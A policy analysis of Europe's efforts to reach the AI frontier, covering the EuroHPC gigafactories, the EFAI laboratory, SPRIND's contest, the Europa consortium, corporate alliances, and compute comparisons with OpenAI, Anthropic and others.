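If an expanded large site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, one allocation rule could give a single customer 80,000 of them for six months, or 350 million GPU-hours. Another could give 100 customers 1,000 each. Each of them would then get 4.4 million GPU-hours in six months and would need 40 years to match the single customer's run.

The hundred customers might well do more for the European economy. With about 140 Vera Rubin chips each, they could fine-tune open-weight models for hospitals or engineering firms, or train small specialised models from scratch, but none would reach the frontier.

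The single customer could train a large model in six months, but a developer that wants to sustain a series of models also needs chips for experiments, for serving users and for training the next model. If ten developers took turns over five years, the site might produce ten models that each fell behind within a few months. To keep its models at the frontier, a developer would need the site, or another like it, more or less permanently.

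It also matters what the customer could have done without the site. Let qᵢ be customer i's chance of reaching the frontier without it and rᵢ the chance with it. The site changes the expected number of frontier lineages by

Σ (rᵢ − qᵢ)

If a gigafactory raised the chance that a developer like Mistral reaches the frontier from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, it would add an expected 0.15 frontier model lineages. Renting the same chips to OpenAI would add none, because OpenAI is already at the frontier. Renting them to a hundred small customers would add almost none, because their chances of reaching the frontier would be close to zero with or without the site.

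The published rules allow computing time to be concentrated on a few users or spread among many, but they increasingly favour spreading it. A site may begin with a few big "anchor" customers, including the large American cloud companies, to cover its costs. It must then have a plan, with dates, to rely on them less and serve more of Europe's companies, researchers and public bodies. This plan counts towards the business strategy score, which is worth 10 of the 100 quality points. Bidders must also show that their equipment can handle large training runs, and at least 75,000 H100-equivalents of an expanded site must be in one place. But the award criteria give no points for reserving a large block of computing time for a new European frontier developer.

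A typical site would probably start with one or two large commercial tenants and a small public share, then shift towards many smaller customers as it grew. A European developer could be one of the large tenants if it had the money, but it could then also rent or build elsewhere.

### Criticisms and replies

Stan's main complaint is that most of the money is not guaranteed. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) acknowledges that most of the public funds will come from the next EU budget, and says the public purchases reduce the risk for private investors. That is a fair defence of the first phase, where the commitments are firm, but it works less well for the expansion, because bidders have to present a binding plan for it while the EU promises them nothing. If the money never comes, the seven sites could stay at their opening minimum of 220,000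 H100-equivalents in total, little more than a third of the target.

Stan also points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, and EuroHPC encourages bidders to introduce European chips during the expansion. The letters may shorten the wait for chips, but they don't make Europe less dependent on the United States, whose government could restrict exports. EuroHPC's list of sample chips for comparing bids has 11 entries, all from American companies.

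Another concern is that governments will spread out the sites to keep everyone happy. EuroHPC expects up to seven sites in at least seven member states, and bids that span several countries can score higher for impact. EuroHPC JU says that member states will play no part in evaluating or choosing bids, and that its Governing Board will decide with advice from independent experts. This may well keep national lobbying out of the scoring. But a consortium also needs its host government to pay a share, so a country that commits no money gets no site, however good its location. Spreading out the sites also limits frontier training, because one site with 600,000 H100-equivalents could support a much larger run than seven smaller, separate ones.

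Open Future, a European digital policy group, doubts that there is enough European demand to fill the sites. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent much of Europe's new data centre space, and customers like them could make a gigafactory profitable. Their services there might be exempt from the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site. In a March 2026 letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, the European AI Forum asked EuroHPC on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies to reserve capacity for European users.

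EuroHPC's call for gigafactory bids requires bidders to show evidence of demand, such as letters from future customers, and every site must screen its users. If a foreign customer might threaten the EU's security or autonomy, the Commission and the governments that fund the site must approve the contract first. These conditions could keep out a dangerous customer, but they don't create demand from European customers. Apart from the hours that governments buy, the call reserves no fixed share of computing time for European companies.

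### What the scheme does to the number of lineages

The gigafactories would not absorb any developers, so a is 0 in the counting rule. No developer would have to stop training or merge, and a company that rented chips at Sines would keep its own staff, data and weights. A site might compete with companies like Mistral for electricity and chips, but hardly enough to make one of them stop developing models.

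The scheme mainly supplies computing power. It would add a lineage only if a European developer had the use of a large part of a site for years and reached the frontier because of it. Mistral and EFAI, which has been promised public computing time, are two candidates. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a developer has a 10 per cent chance of getting a large enough share of a site, and that this share would raise its chance of reaching the frontier by 15 percentage points. The expected gain is then 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.015 of a lineage. Tripling both figures would raise the gain to only 0.135.

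Governments could improve those odds without building anything more if they agreed in advance to combine their computing hours for one developer. Otherwise the largest blocks of time will go to whoever can pay for them in 2028, which may be the American companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

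## European joint laboratories and company alliances

Shared computing centres need developers to use them, and European governments have been trying to create these developers. By December 2026 they had launched a joint laboratory, run contests for teams that want to train large models, and encouraged big companies to work together on AI. A few companies have also bought stakes in each other or merged across borders without waiting for governments.

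### EFAI's form, money and computing power

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. They want an open, non-profit laboratory that combines public computing power with private money, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The laboratory would take on research that is too slow for venture capital alone and needs more computing and engineering than a university can supply.

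The founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which EU member states run a digital project together. At least three states must apply, and the Commission then creates the EDIC by a decision. The Commission has promised to speed up the approval. Since national parliaments do not have to ratify anything, an EDIC should be quicker to set up than the treaty-based research centre that Hoos and Irgens want, but it would not by itself guarantee long-term funding. Member states must also hold most of the votes in an EDIC, which could cause friction because most of EFAI's cash so far is private.

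The initial budget is more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of seed money over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The seven states plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, also for five years. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the states still have to settle how much each will contribute.

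The €1 billion probably does not include the computing time. The private pledge accounts for all but about €200 million of it, and if that paid for 500 million GPU-hours, each hour would cost 40 cents, which is very cheap for a modern AI chip. At €2 an hour, the invented price used above for the gigafactories, the computing time would be worth another €1 billion, so the whole package might come to about €2 billion.

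A hundred million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips around the clock, three times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. It is also nearly half the yearly capacity of the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has about 24,000 AI chips and also serves climate scientists and physicists, so the states will probably have to spread the hours across several machines. That is fine for small experiments, but a single large training run can't easily use chips in three countries at once. The type of chip also matters, because one of Nvidia's newest can do more work in an hour than an H100 can in seven.

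EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It already has an advisory committee, which includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

### Beyond large language models

The founders want EFAI to study alternatives to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. One alternative is a world model, which learns to predict how its physical surroundings will change, such as where a cup will land if a robot drops it. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the French site FrenchWeb, gives world models as an example of what the laboratory will study.

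World models are a poor example for the argument that private investors won't pay for this kind of research. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded the Paris company AMI Labs to develop them, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026, more than EFAI's private partners have promised over five years. EFAI would still differ from such a company because it plans to practise open science and does not owe its investors a return. It could also study ideas that have no famous founder behind them.

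A laboratory that develops a truly new architecture (the basic design of the model) usually has to train its own weights, because weights only work in the design they were trained for. This has the useful side effect of adding to the number of model lineages. Researchers can sometimes convert part of an old model or train a new one on its outputs instead, but either shortcut could carry over some of the old model's flaws. Still, EFAI is more likely to train from scratch than a laboratory whose job is to deliver a good European chatbot by next year.

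### From "Frontier" to "Future"

EFAI is very probably the continuation of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which was announced in November 2025, the same month France and Germany held a digital sovereignty summit in Berlin. The initials are the same, both names describe a European effort in advanced AI, and France and Germany are founders of EFAI. It would be odd for the same governments to start a second initiative with the same abbreviation a year later and abandon the first without announcing it.

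The name changed from "Frontier" to "Future", which matters because the two words imply different standards of success. A frontier laboratory fails if its models are much worse than the best ones, but a "future" laboratory can succeed by finding a better way to train robots, even if it never releases a strong general model. The launch announcement mostly describes the second kind of success, including scientific breakthroughs, start-ups and keeping talented researchers in Europe. Telecompaper, however, describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier models that is supposed to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, which excellent papers alone would not do.

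Operations are planned to start about a year and a half after the first announcement, and the rising cost of computing over that time may help explain the new emphasis. Governments that can't keep increasing their contributions have a good reason to look for a different route instead of following the leaders and falling further behind. A different route is also convenient for these governments because it lets them avoid a test they might fail.

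The membership now extends beyond France and Germany to Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. All seven founders are in the EU. Britain, which has far more experience with frontier AI than most of them, is not a member, and neither are Switzerland and Canada. The Centre for Future Generations wanted all three as founding members of its laboratory.

### What EFAI could add

EFAI does not require any developer to stop training models. The Élysée says Europe must continue to support its existing companies and start-ups while it launches the laboratory. EFAI might hire researchers away from Mistral or AMI Labs, but neither company has a frontier model, so even a serious loss of staff would not reduce the current number of frontier lineages. In the counting rule, *a* is therefore 0.

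The value of j is harder to estimate. EFAI will publish much of what it learns because it is committed to open science, and the laboratory that discovers a method isn't always the one that benefits. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later, then overtook Google and stayed ahead for several years. If EFAI published a better design in 2029, American and Chinese companies with far more chips could use it within months.

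The chance of a new lineage is therefore the probability that EFAI finds something important, multiplied by the probability that EFAI or a European company then reaches the frontier with it. If the first is 10 per cent and the second 20 per cent (both figures are invented), the expected gain is 0.02 of a lineage. Keeping the method secret might double the second probability, but it would also deprive European universities and start-ups, who are supposed to be the main beneficiaries, of the result.

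Publication could also have the drawback of making the lineages less independent. If all the leading developers adopted the same new design, a hidden flaw in it would appear in every lineage at once, even if the number of lineages stayed the same or rose by one.

EFAI's founders hope that it will give rise to new companies, and one of these could add a lineage even if the laboratory itself never tried to. Suppose that three researchers leave EFAI, raise private money and train a model from scratch. Their company would count as a new lineage once it reached the frontier. The seven states would not control its model, and they would have a special right to use it only if they had written that right into EFAI's licences beforehand.

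The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), another joint laboratory with less funding, connects research centres in 17 countries. In November 2026 it won the Commission's contest to pilot a virtual institute under RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). The IDEAS institute is ELAI's only Polish partner. A virtual institute lets scientists work together from their own institutions, much as CLAIRE's supporters proposed in 2018 but without the central Hub. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it is poorly suited to training a frontier model, which needs one large team and one large computer.

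### Germany's contest for new laboratories

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is spending €125 million on Next Frontier AI, a contest that starts with up to ten teams and narrows them to three. SPRIND expects each of the three to raise far more from private investors.

The teams will need to raise private money. Split equally among ten teams, SPRIND's €125 million would give each €12.5 million. Even if the three finalists got all of it, each would receive less than €42 million, which pays for a good research group and some experiments. The public money is mainly a way to find out which teams deserve private investors' attention.

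An example with invented figures shows how valuable this information could be. Suppose that one of the ten teams would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the frontier with enough money and the others would have none. If SPRIND picked three finalists at random, the good team would be among them 30 per cent of the time, and the expected gain would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 of a lineage. A jury that chose the good team as a finalist 80 per cent of the time would raise this to 0.16. It would do so without adding any chips, by making the available money more likely to go to the right people.

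The contest is almost the opposite of an Airbus-style merger because it funds competing teams. This makes sense early on, when nobody knows which approach will work and experiments are fairly cheap, but less so once the finalists need to train very large models. If reaching the frontier took €3 billion and the three finalists had raised €1 billion each, none of them could do it alone, but a merged company might. SPRIND could then do more good by helping them merge than by choosing a winner.

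No frontier developer has to stop work for the contest. Up to seven teams will lose their public funding, and some of their members may join the finalists. The contest will start new model lineages only if the winners train their own weights. A small team has a strong incentive to try downloaded Chinese or American weights first because doing so saves a lot of money.

### The Commission picks Europa

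The European Commission also ran a contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and chose a consortium called Europa. The consortium is led by Domyn, an Italian AI company whose customers include banks and other heavily regulated businesses. Europa will train a model with about 400 billion parameters (weights).

The Commission's earlier contest for large models spread its support much more widely. In 2024 it divided 8 million hours of supercomputer time among four companies, which had to train models of at least 30 billion parameters. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released a model for European languages the following year. The contest produced several small models with different strengths, whereas Europa should produce one model more than ten times as large.

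The size allows a rough estimate of the computing involved. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. A common rule from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per weight, which would be 8 trillion tokens for this model. The total is then

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or roughly what Belfield estimates for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. On H100 chips at ordinary efficiency, it would take about 13 million GPU-hours, or less than two months of the computing time that the seven states plan to give EFAI. Europa could use considerably less if each token passed through only part of the model, as in many recent designs, or more if it trained on a larger amount of text.

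A model of this size would be useful to European companies and governments, and building it would give the consortium's engineers practice in running a big training job. The model is unlikely to be at the frontier in 2027, so j is 0 for it under the counting rule, although a much better successor could change that.

When Domyn was still called iGenius, it produced Colosseum 355B through what Nvidia described as continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on a large amount of new text. This is a sensible method for a company with limited money, but the resulting model still builds on an earlier one. If Europa trains its new model from scratch, it could show this by publishing its training records.

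The members of Europa don't have to merge or give up their own models. The contest could still discourage a competitor indirectly, since public supercomputer time given to Europa can't go to anyone else. But a company that needed this time to survive would not have been close to the frontier, so *a* is again 0.

### The eight companies in Paris

EFAI was one part of the summit that Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired at the Élysée Palace on 2 December. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists the eight companies the event was named after: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Von der Leyen told them that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous.

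The companies put forward eight projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* gives details of several.

| Companies | What they plan | Possible effect on model development |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML | Computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models | Could help Mistral train larger models |
| BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML | Large centres for designing AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots | None directly |
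| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | AI models for designing and testing vehicles | Specialised models |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI for the next generation of low-emission aircraft | Specialised tools |

The computing plan is the most relevant to frontier AI. ASML makes the machines that chip factories use to print the finest circuits, but it doesn't develop general AI models. Mistral does, and more computing power would let it train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. The plan would therefore strengthen an existing lineage without leading any developer to stop training or a new one to start. If it raised Mistral's chance of reaching the frontier from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected number of frontier lineages would rise by 0.05.

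Mistral might build the vehicle models by training one of its general models further on crash tests and engineering drawings from BMW and Siemens, or the partners might train a small model from scratch on simulations. Even an entirely new model would not be a frontier lineage, because it would be good at only one job. The partners' data could help Mistral indirectly if it were allowed to use them for its general models, but car makers guard their designs carefully and would probably refuse.

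The chip centres come closest to a jointly run business. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) describes a plan by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, for a privately funded centre that would combine the needs of car makers, robot makers, aerospace companies and the defence industry. The centre should produce its first designs by 2028. Sharing a design saves money because an advanced chip costs about the same to design whether a factory makes a thousand or a million. But these chips would go inside cars and robots, and training a large model needs a different kind.

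Kitson also reports that the companies have not yet settled how to fund and carry out the projects. They have been coordinating since February 2025, so the slow progress is a little discouraging. The French presidency estimates that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy in 2030–2035, which would be nearly 1 per cent of the EU's output. That estimate deserves some scepticism because the projects are moving slowly and don't yet have a budget.

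More public and private money is on the way. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects in Paris, worth more than €3 billion in total. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that in September, 19 EU countries had started a separate programme for industrial AI, which should receive more than €10 billion. It is an "important project of common European interest", which lets governments subsidise companies more generously than EU law normally allows. The programme could pay for a lot of useful AI in factories, but industrial AI doesn't need to be at the frontier, and many manufacturers would be happy with a smaller model that runs cheaply on their own computers.

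### Why the alliance is not an Airbus

Airbus brought together companies that made the same product. Of the eight companies in Paris, only Mistral trains large general models as a business. The others are mainly its customers or suppliers or, in ASML's case, its investor, so merging all eight would not change the number of companies developing such models.

An alliance of this kind can still help Mistral find buyers, a problem Airbus also had. Airbus depended on airlines willing to order from a new manufacturer. Mistral needs large companies that will pay for its models even when a better American one is available, and BMW, Siemens and Airbus could be such customers. Their contracts might pay for the next training run, but they would also push Mistral to build what industrial customers want this year, which may not bring it closer to AGI.

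In a joint opinion piece in May, the companies called for simpler AI rules and a more consolidated industrial landscape. Consolidation means mergers of some kind, but nothing announced in Paris transfers ownership of a model developer.

In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French company Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion, which gave it a stake of about 11 per cent. ASML therefore has more to lose if Mistral fails than an ordinary customer would. But the stake doesn't give it control, and Mistral kept its own staff, data and model weights.

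The Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could buy stakes in companies that develop AI, chips or space technology. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, which is a precedent for governments part-owning a joint champion. The fund would be a step towards a similar company in AI if it bought shares in several model developers and then pressed them to merge, but merely giving each of them money would help them stay separate.

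### Mergers and takeovers across borders

Companies have come closest to an Airbus-style merger. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha announced that they would combine, with investment from Schwarz Group, Aleph Alpha's most important backer. Both developers had trained their own language models, sold mainly to businesses and governments, and advertised themselves as alternatives to American suppliers. None of the government programmes has brought about a merger of ownership between developers in different allied countries.

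Unlike the Airbus partners, Cohere and Aleph Alpha are merging without decades of prior joint work, and Cohere is clearly the senior partner. Neither the Canadian nor the German government had to give up a national programme.

Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha has little effect on the frontier. Aleph Alpha was once Germany's great hope for a large general model, but in 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to make a business, and the company turned to software that helps customers use AI. By then it had almost no chance of reaching the frontier on its own, so the merger raises the expected number of frontier lineages if it improves Cohere's chance at all. It probably does, because Cohere gains German customers and a rich investor, but the improvement may be very small, since Cohere was itself a long way behind the leaders.

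Schwarz is also a founding partner of EFAI through Schwarz Digits, so it is helping to fund both a merged company and a new laboratory. That is reasonable for a business that wants to sell European cloud computing, because it can gain from either, but it means that private money isn't all going to one European champion.

American companies have also bought other European developers. AMD, another of EFAI's founding partners, bought Finland's Silo AI in 2024. In 2025 the American translation company TransPerfect bought Unbabel, a Lisbon company that had helped to train EuroLLM, a family of open models for European languages. Neither developer was near the frontier, so the count did not change. But the sales limit what European governments can pool, because a state can't put an American-owned company into a joint European project without the owner's consent.

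| Programme or deal | Who stops training separately | Who starts | Trained from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Nobody | A new laboratory, and perhaps companies that grow out of it | Probably, if it develops new architectures |
| ELAI | Nobody | No single new developer | Depends on the research project |
| Next Frontier AI | Perhaps some losing teams | Up to three new developers | Depends on the team |
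| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Nobody | The Europa consortium | Not certain |
| The eight companies' projects | Nobody | Nobody at the frontier | Mistral's main models are |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Aleph Alpha, which had largely stopped already | Nobody | No new lineage from the merger itself |

If governments wanted a true Airbus of AI, they would have to start with Mistral, since it is the strongest European developer and still independent. Domyn or the Cohere group could join it. Mistral's owners would have to accept a smaller share of a larger company, and the governments would have to persuade them that the partners brought something Mistral could not buy or hire. This was easy to show for Airbus because each member had factories, engineers and a national airline likely to order the aircraft. AI developers have fewer such assets. Researchers can change employers, anyone with enough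 money can buy chips, and a weaker partner's old weights are almost useless once a better model exists. Mistral might therefore reasonably prefer to receive funding without taking on partners.

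## Whether the money and compute are enough to reach the frontier

Mistral might prefer money without partners, but European governments have not offered anyone the sums that the leading companies spend. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use at least a hundred times as much computing power as EFAI will have. EFAI is therefore very unlikely to add another line of frontier models by training the same kind of model the same way. Its chances depend on whether a follower can reach the frontier with much less computing power.

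### From GPU-hours to FLOP

EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year (100,000,000 / 8,760). How much training they could do depends on their speed in practice. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a 16-bit format common in training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose that 4 × 10¹⁴ of those operations are useful. EFAI's yearly total is then

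10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is a little generous. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that Chinese developers get only 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed from the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates, EFAI would have 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Newer chips would raise the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts each processor in Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 H100s, based on theoretical 8-bit performance. A hundred million hours on those processors would give about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same hours on Vera Rubin chips, which EuroHPC counts as 7.26 H100s each, would give about 10²⁷. But public supercomputers keep their chips for years, and JUPITER's are from the H100's generation, so the H100-based total is more realistic for EFAI's first years.

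EFAI would not use all its computing time on a single training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of that went on the final training runs of its released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Final runs took 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. If EFAI divided its computing time in similar proportions, its final runs would together use between 1.4 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. EFAI could instead put half its time into one model and reach 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that would leave much less time for testing new designs, which is EFAI's main purpose.

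Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. EFAI would have to use its entire allocation for three and a half years to match that. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use somewhat over 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The leading companies no longer publish enough to check this extrapolation.

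### The leaders' chips and budgets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-equipped developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company disclosed its electricity capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch converted into a number of chips. The estimate for Anthropic is based mainly on a memo from OpenAI, its competitor. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and other business, so it is hard to tell how many their AI laboratories get.

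The table gives Epoch's 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The FLOP column applies the conversion above to every chip for a full year, so it is an upper limit on the compute each developer could use for training.

| Developer or project | H100-equivalents | FLOP a year | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m (1.25–2.19m) | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | About $50bn on computing in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m (1.01–2.55m) | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | No separate figure |
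| Anthropic | 1.19m (0.84–1.72m) | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | Nearly $10bn on computing in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Centre for Future Generations' plan | About 1.01m | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | €31.5bn over three years |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m (0.61–1.64m) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | No separate figure |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62m (0.55–0.70m) | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | No separate figure |
| One large gigafactory after expansion | At least 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | At least €4–5bn to build |
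| EFAI | About 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Over €1bn, plus the computing time |

The Centre for Future Generations' plan for 200,000 GB200 units does much better than EFAI. Its 400,000 processors would supply 400,000 × 8,760, or about 3.5 billion, GPU-hours a year. That is 35 times EFAI's allocation in hours and, because the chips are newer, nearly 90 times in computing power. (Epoch's rate for the GB200 is lower than EuroHPC's, which is why the plan comes to 1 million H100-equivalents here and not 1.4 million.)

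A laboratory of that size would have been a serious competitor at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using about half its computing power to serve customers, which left the equivalent of some 870,000 H100s for research and training. A laboratory with few customers could have put all of its million H100-equivalents into research. The think tank's estimate of the scale needed was therefore about right for the date it had in mind, but that date has passed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing power. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, seven times the plan. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the American company Broadcom shipped enough of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026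 alone to provide twice the plan's computing power.

The cost estimate has held up better than the chip count. At Epoch's figure of 2,090 watts per processor, the chips would need about 836 megawatts, well above the 470 that Juijn and colleagues planned for. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, which implies about $32 billion, or €28 billion, for an 836-megawatt one. The plan allows €24.5 billion for chips, connections and buildings.

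Anthropic is now spending almost $40 billion a year on computing. The €800 million that EFAI's private partners have promised over five years would cover just over eight days of that. The Élysée justified EFAI by saying that no European country or company could assemble the necessary resources alone. That may be true of the resources a frontier laboratory needs, but a single European country or company could provide what has been pledged so far. At €2 an hour, EFAI's computing time is worth €200 million a year, less than a sixth of what ASML invested in Mistral.

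The leading companies have also made very long-term spending commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI raised its projected computing bill from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These plans depend on future sales and investors, and some of the spending may never happen. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, enough to cover its present computing bill for more than three years even if it sold nothing. A stock market crash would slow the leading companies but still leave them far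 larger than EFAI.

Long contracts also make computing cheaper. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to a charge for matching staff donations and to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. A joint project that waits for each year's budget vote would pay the higher short-notice price, and the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026.

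### Catching up with less

The most common reply is that training keeps getting cheaper. A follower can read what others publish, hear which ideas worked and skip many of the failed experiments. This helps followers more than leaders, who have to pay for those experiments. Denain and Wu point out that, if the effect is large, companies behind the frontier should be able to use a bigger share of their computing for final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. Much of MiniMax's share also comes from one family of video models, and without them it falls to about 12 per cent. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

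Even if the effect is real, it has a limit. If a leader spends 10 per cent of its research compute on final runs, a follower that did no experiments would still need at least a tenth of the leader's research compute to match those runs. EFAI has about 1/76 of the compute OpenAI was using for research at the end of 2025.

The cheapest way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation helps only followers, since a leader has no better model to copy. But the resulting model may not count as independently trained, so a joint project could get a good model quickly this way and still have j = 0.

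Chinese developers are the best evidence that a large shortage of chips need not mean a large gap in model quality. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7 per cent of that of the largest American data centre. Yet Chinese models trail the frontier by only seven months on average. China's six leading AI companies do this with about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

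Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. EFAI's GPU-hours are worth about the same. So EFAI could plausibly train a respectable model, as Z.ai did, if it hired equally good engineers and let them concentrate on one model. But Z.ai's best downloadable model was still far behind the leaders this autumn, and no Chinese developer has taken the overall lead since 2023. Their record is good evidence that followers can stay close behind, but it doesn't show that they can draw level, as j = 1 requires.

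A new architecture that needed far less compute could change the comparison. The leading developers might be slow to switch because they have thousands of engineers and a great deal of software devoted to present designs. That would favour a small laboratory, but EFAI plans to publish its methods, so its advantage would probably last months rather than years.

The last reply is that AI will soon do much of the research itself, so a small staff with good AI assistants could make up for years of missing experience. Anyone can rent the same assistants once they are on sale, but the leaders can use their newest models before anyone else and have far more chips to run thousands of copies and test their ideas. Anthropic warns investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets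 the company's whole business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI.

AI assistance almost certainly helps leaders more than followers. Suppose it lets a leader make two years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, while a follower with older models and fewer chips makes one and a half. Both are moving faster than before, but the follower falls behind by another half-year of ordinary progress every year.

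### The cost of starting in 2027

If EFAI opens on schedule in the second quarter of 2027 and needs 18 months to hire people, run experiments and train a large model, its first serious attempt will appear around the end of 2028. Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, so a leading developer can learn from many releases while EFAI prepares one.

EFAI's allocation of GPU-hours stays the same for five years, which makes the delay worse. If the compute used for frontier models triples every year, which is slower than the recent trend, the share of EFAI's needs that this allocation covers will fall by two-thirds each year. By the fifth year, it would be 1/81 of what it was in the first. Moving all the hours from H100s to GB200 processors would offset only about ten months of that growth.

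The leaders' growth in computing power may slow by itself. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories can make chips. A project with a steady budget would then lose ground more slowly, but it would be trying to buy chips in a market where two companies were taking four-fifths of the supply, so the slowdown might not help it much.

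### American chips

Under the counting rule, a model that a laboratory trains from scratch is equally independent of OpenAI's models whichever chips it uses, but a European project's dependence on American chips does affect whether its lineage would last. If the United States stopped exports, the chips already in Europe would keep working, but the project could not expand. If frontier compute tripled each year, a one-year ban would reduce the project's compute relative to the frontier to a third of its previous level.

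China's experience suggests that replacing American chips is very hard. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip) as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Together, these figures give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Chinese developers will also keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them, according to Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, because the software tools for domestic chips are unstable and badly documented.

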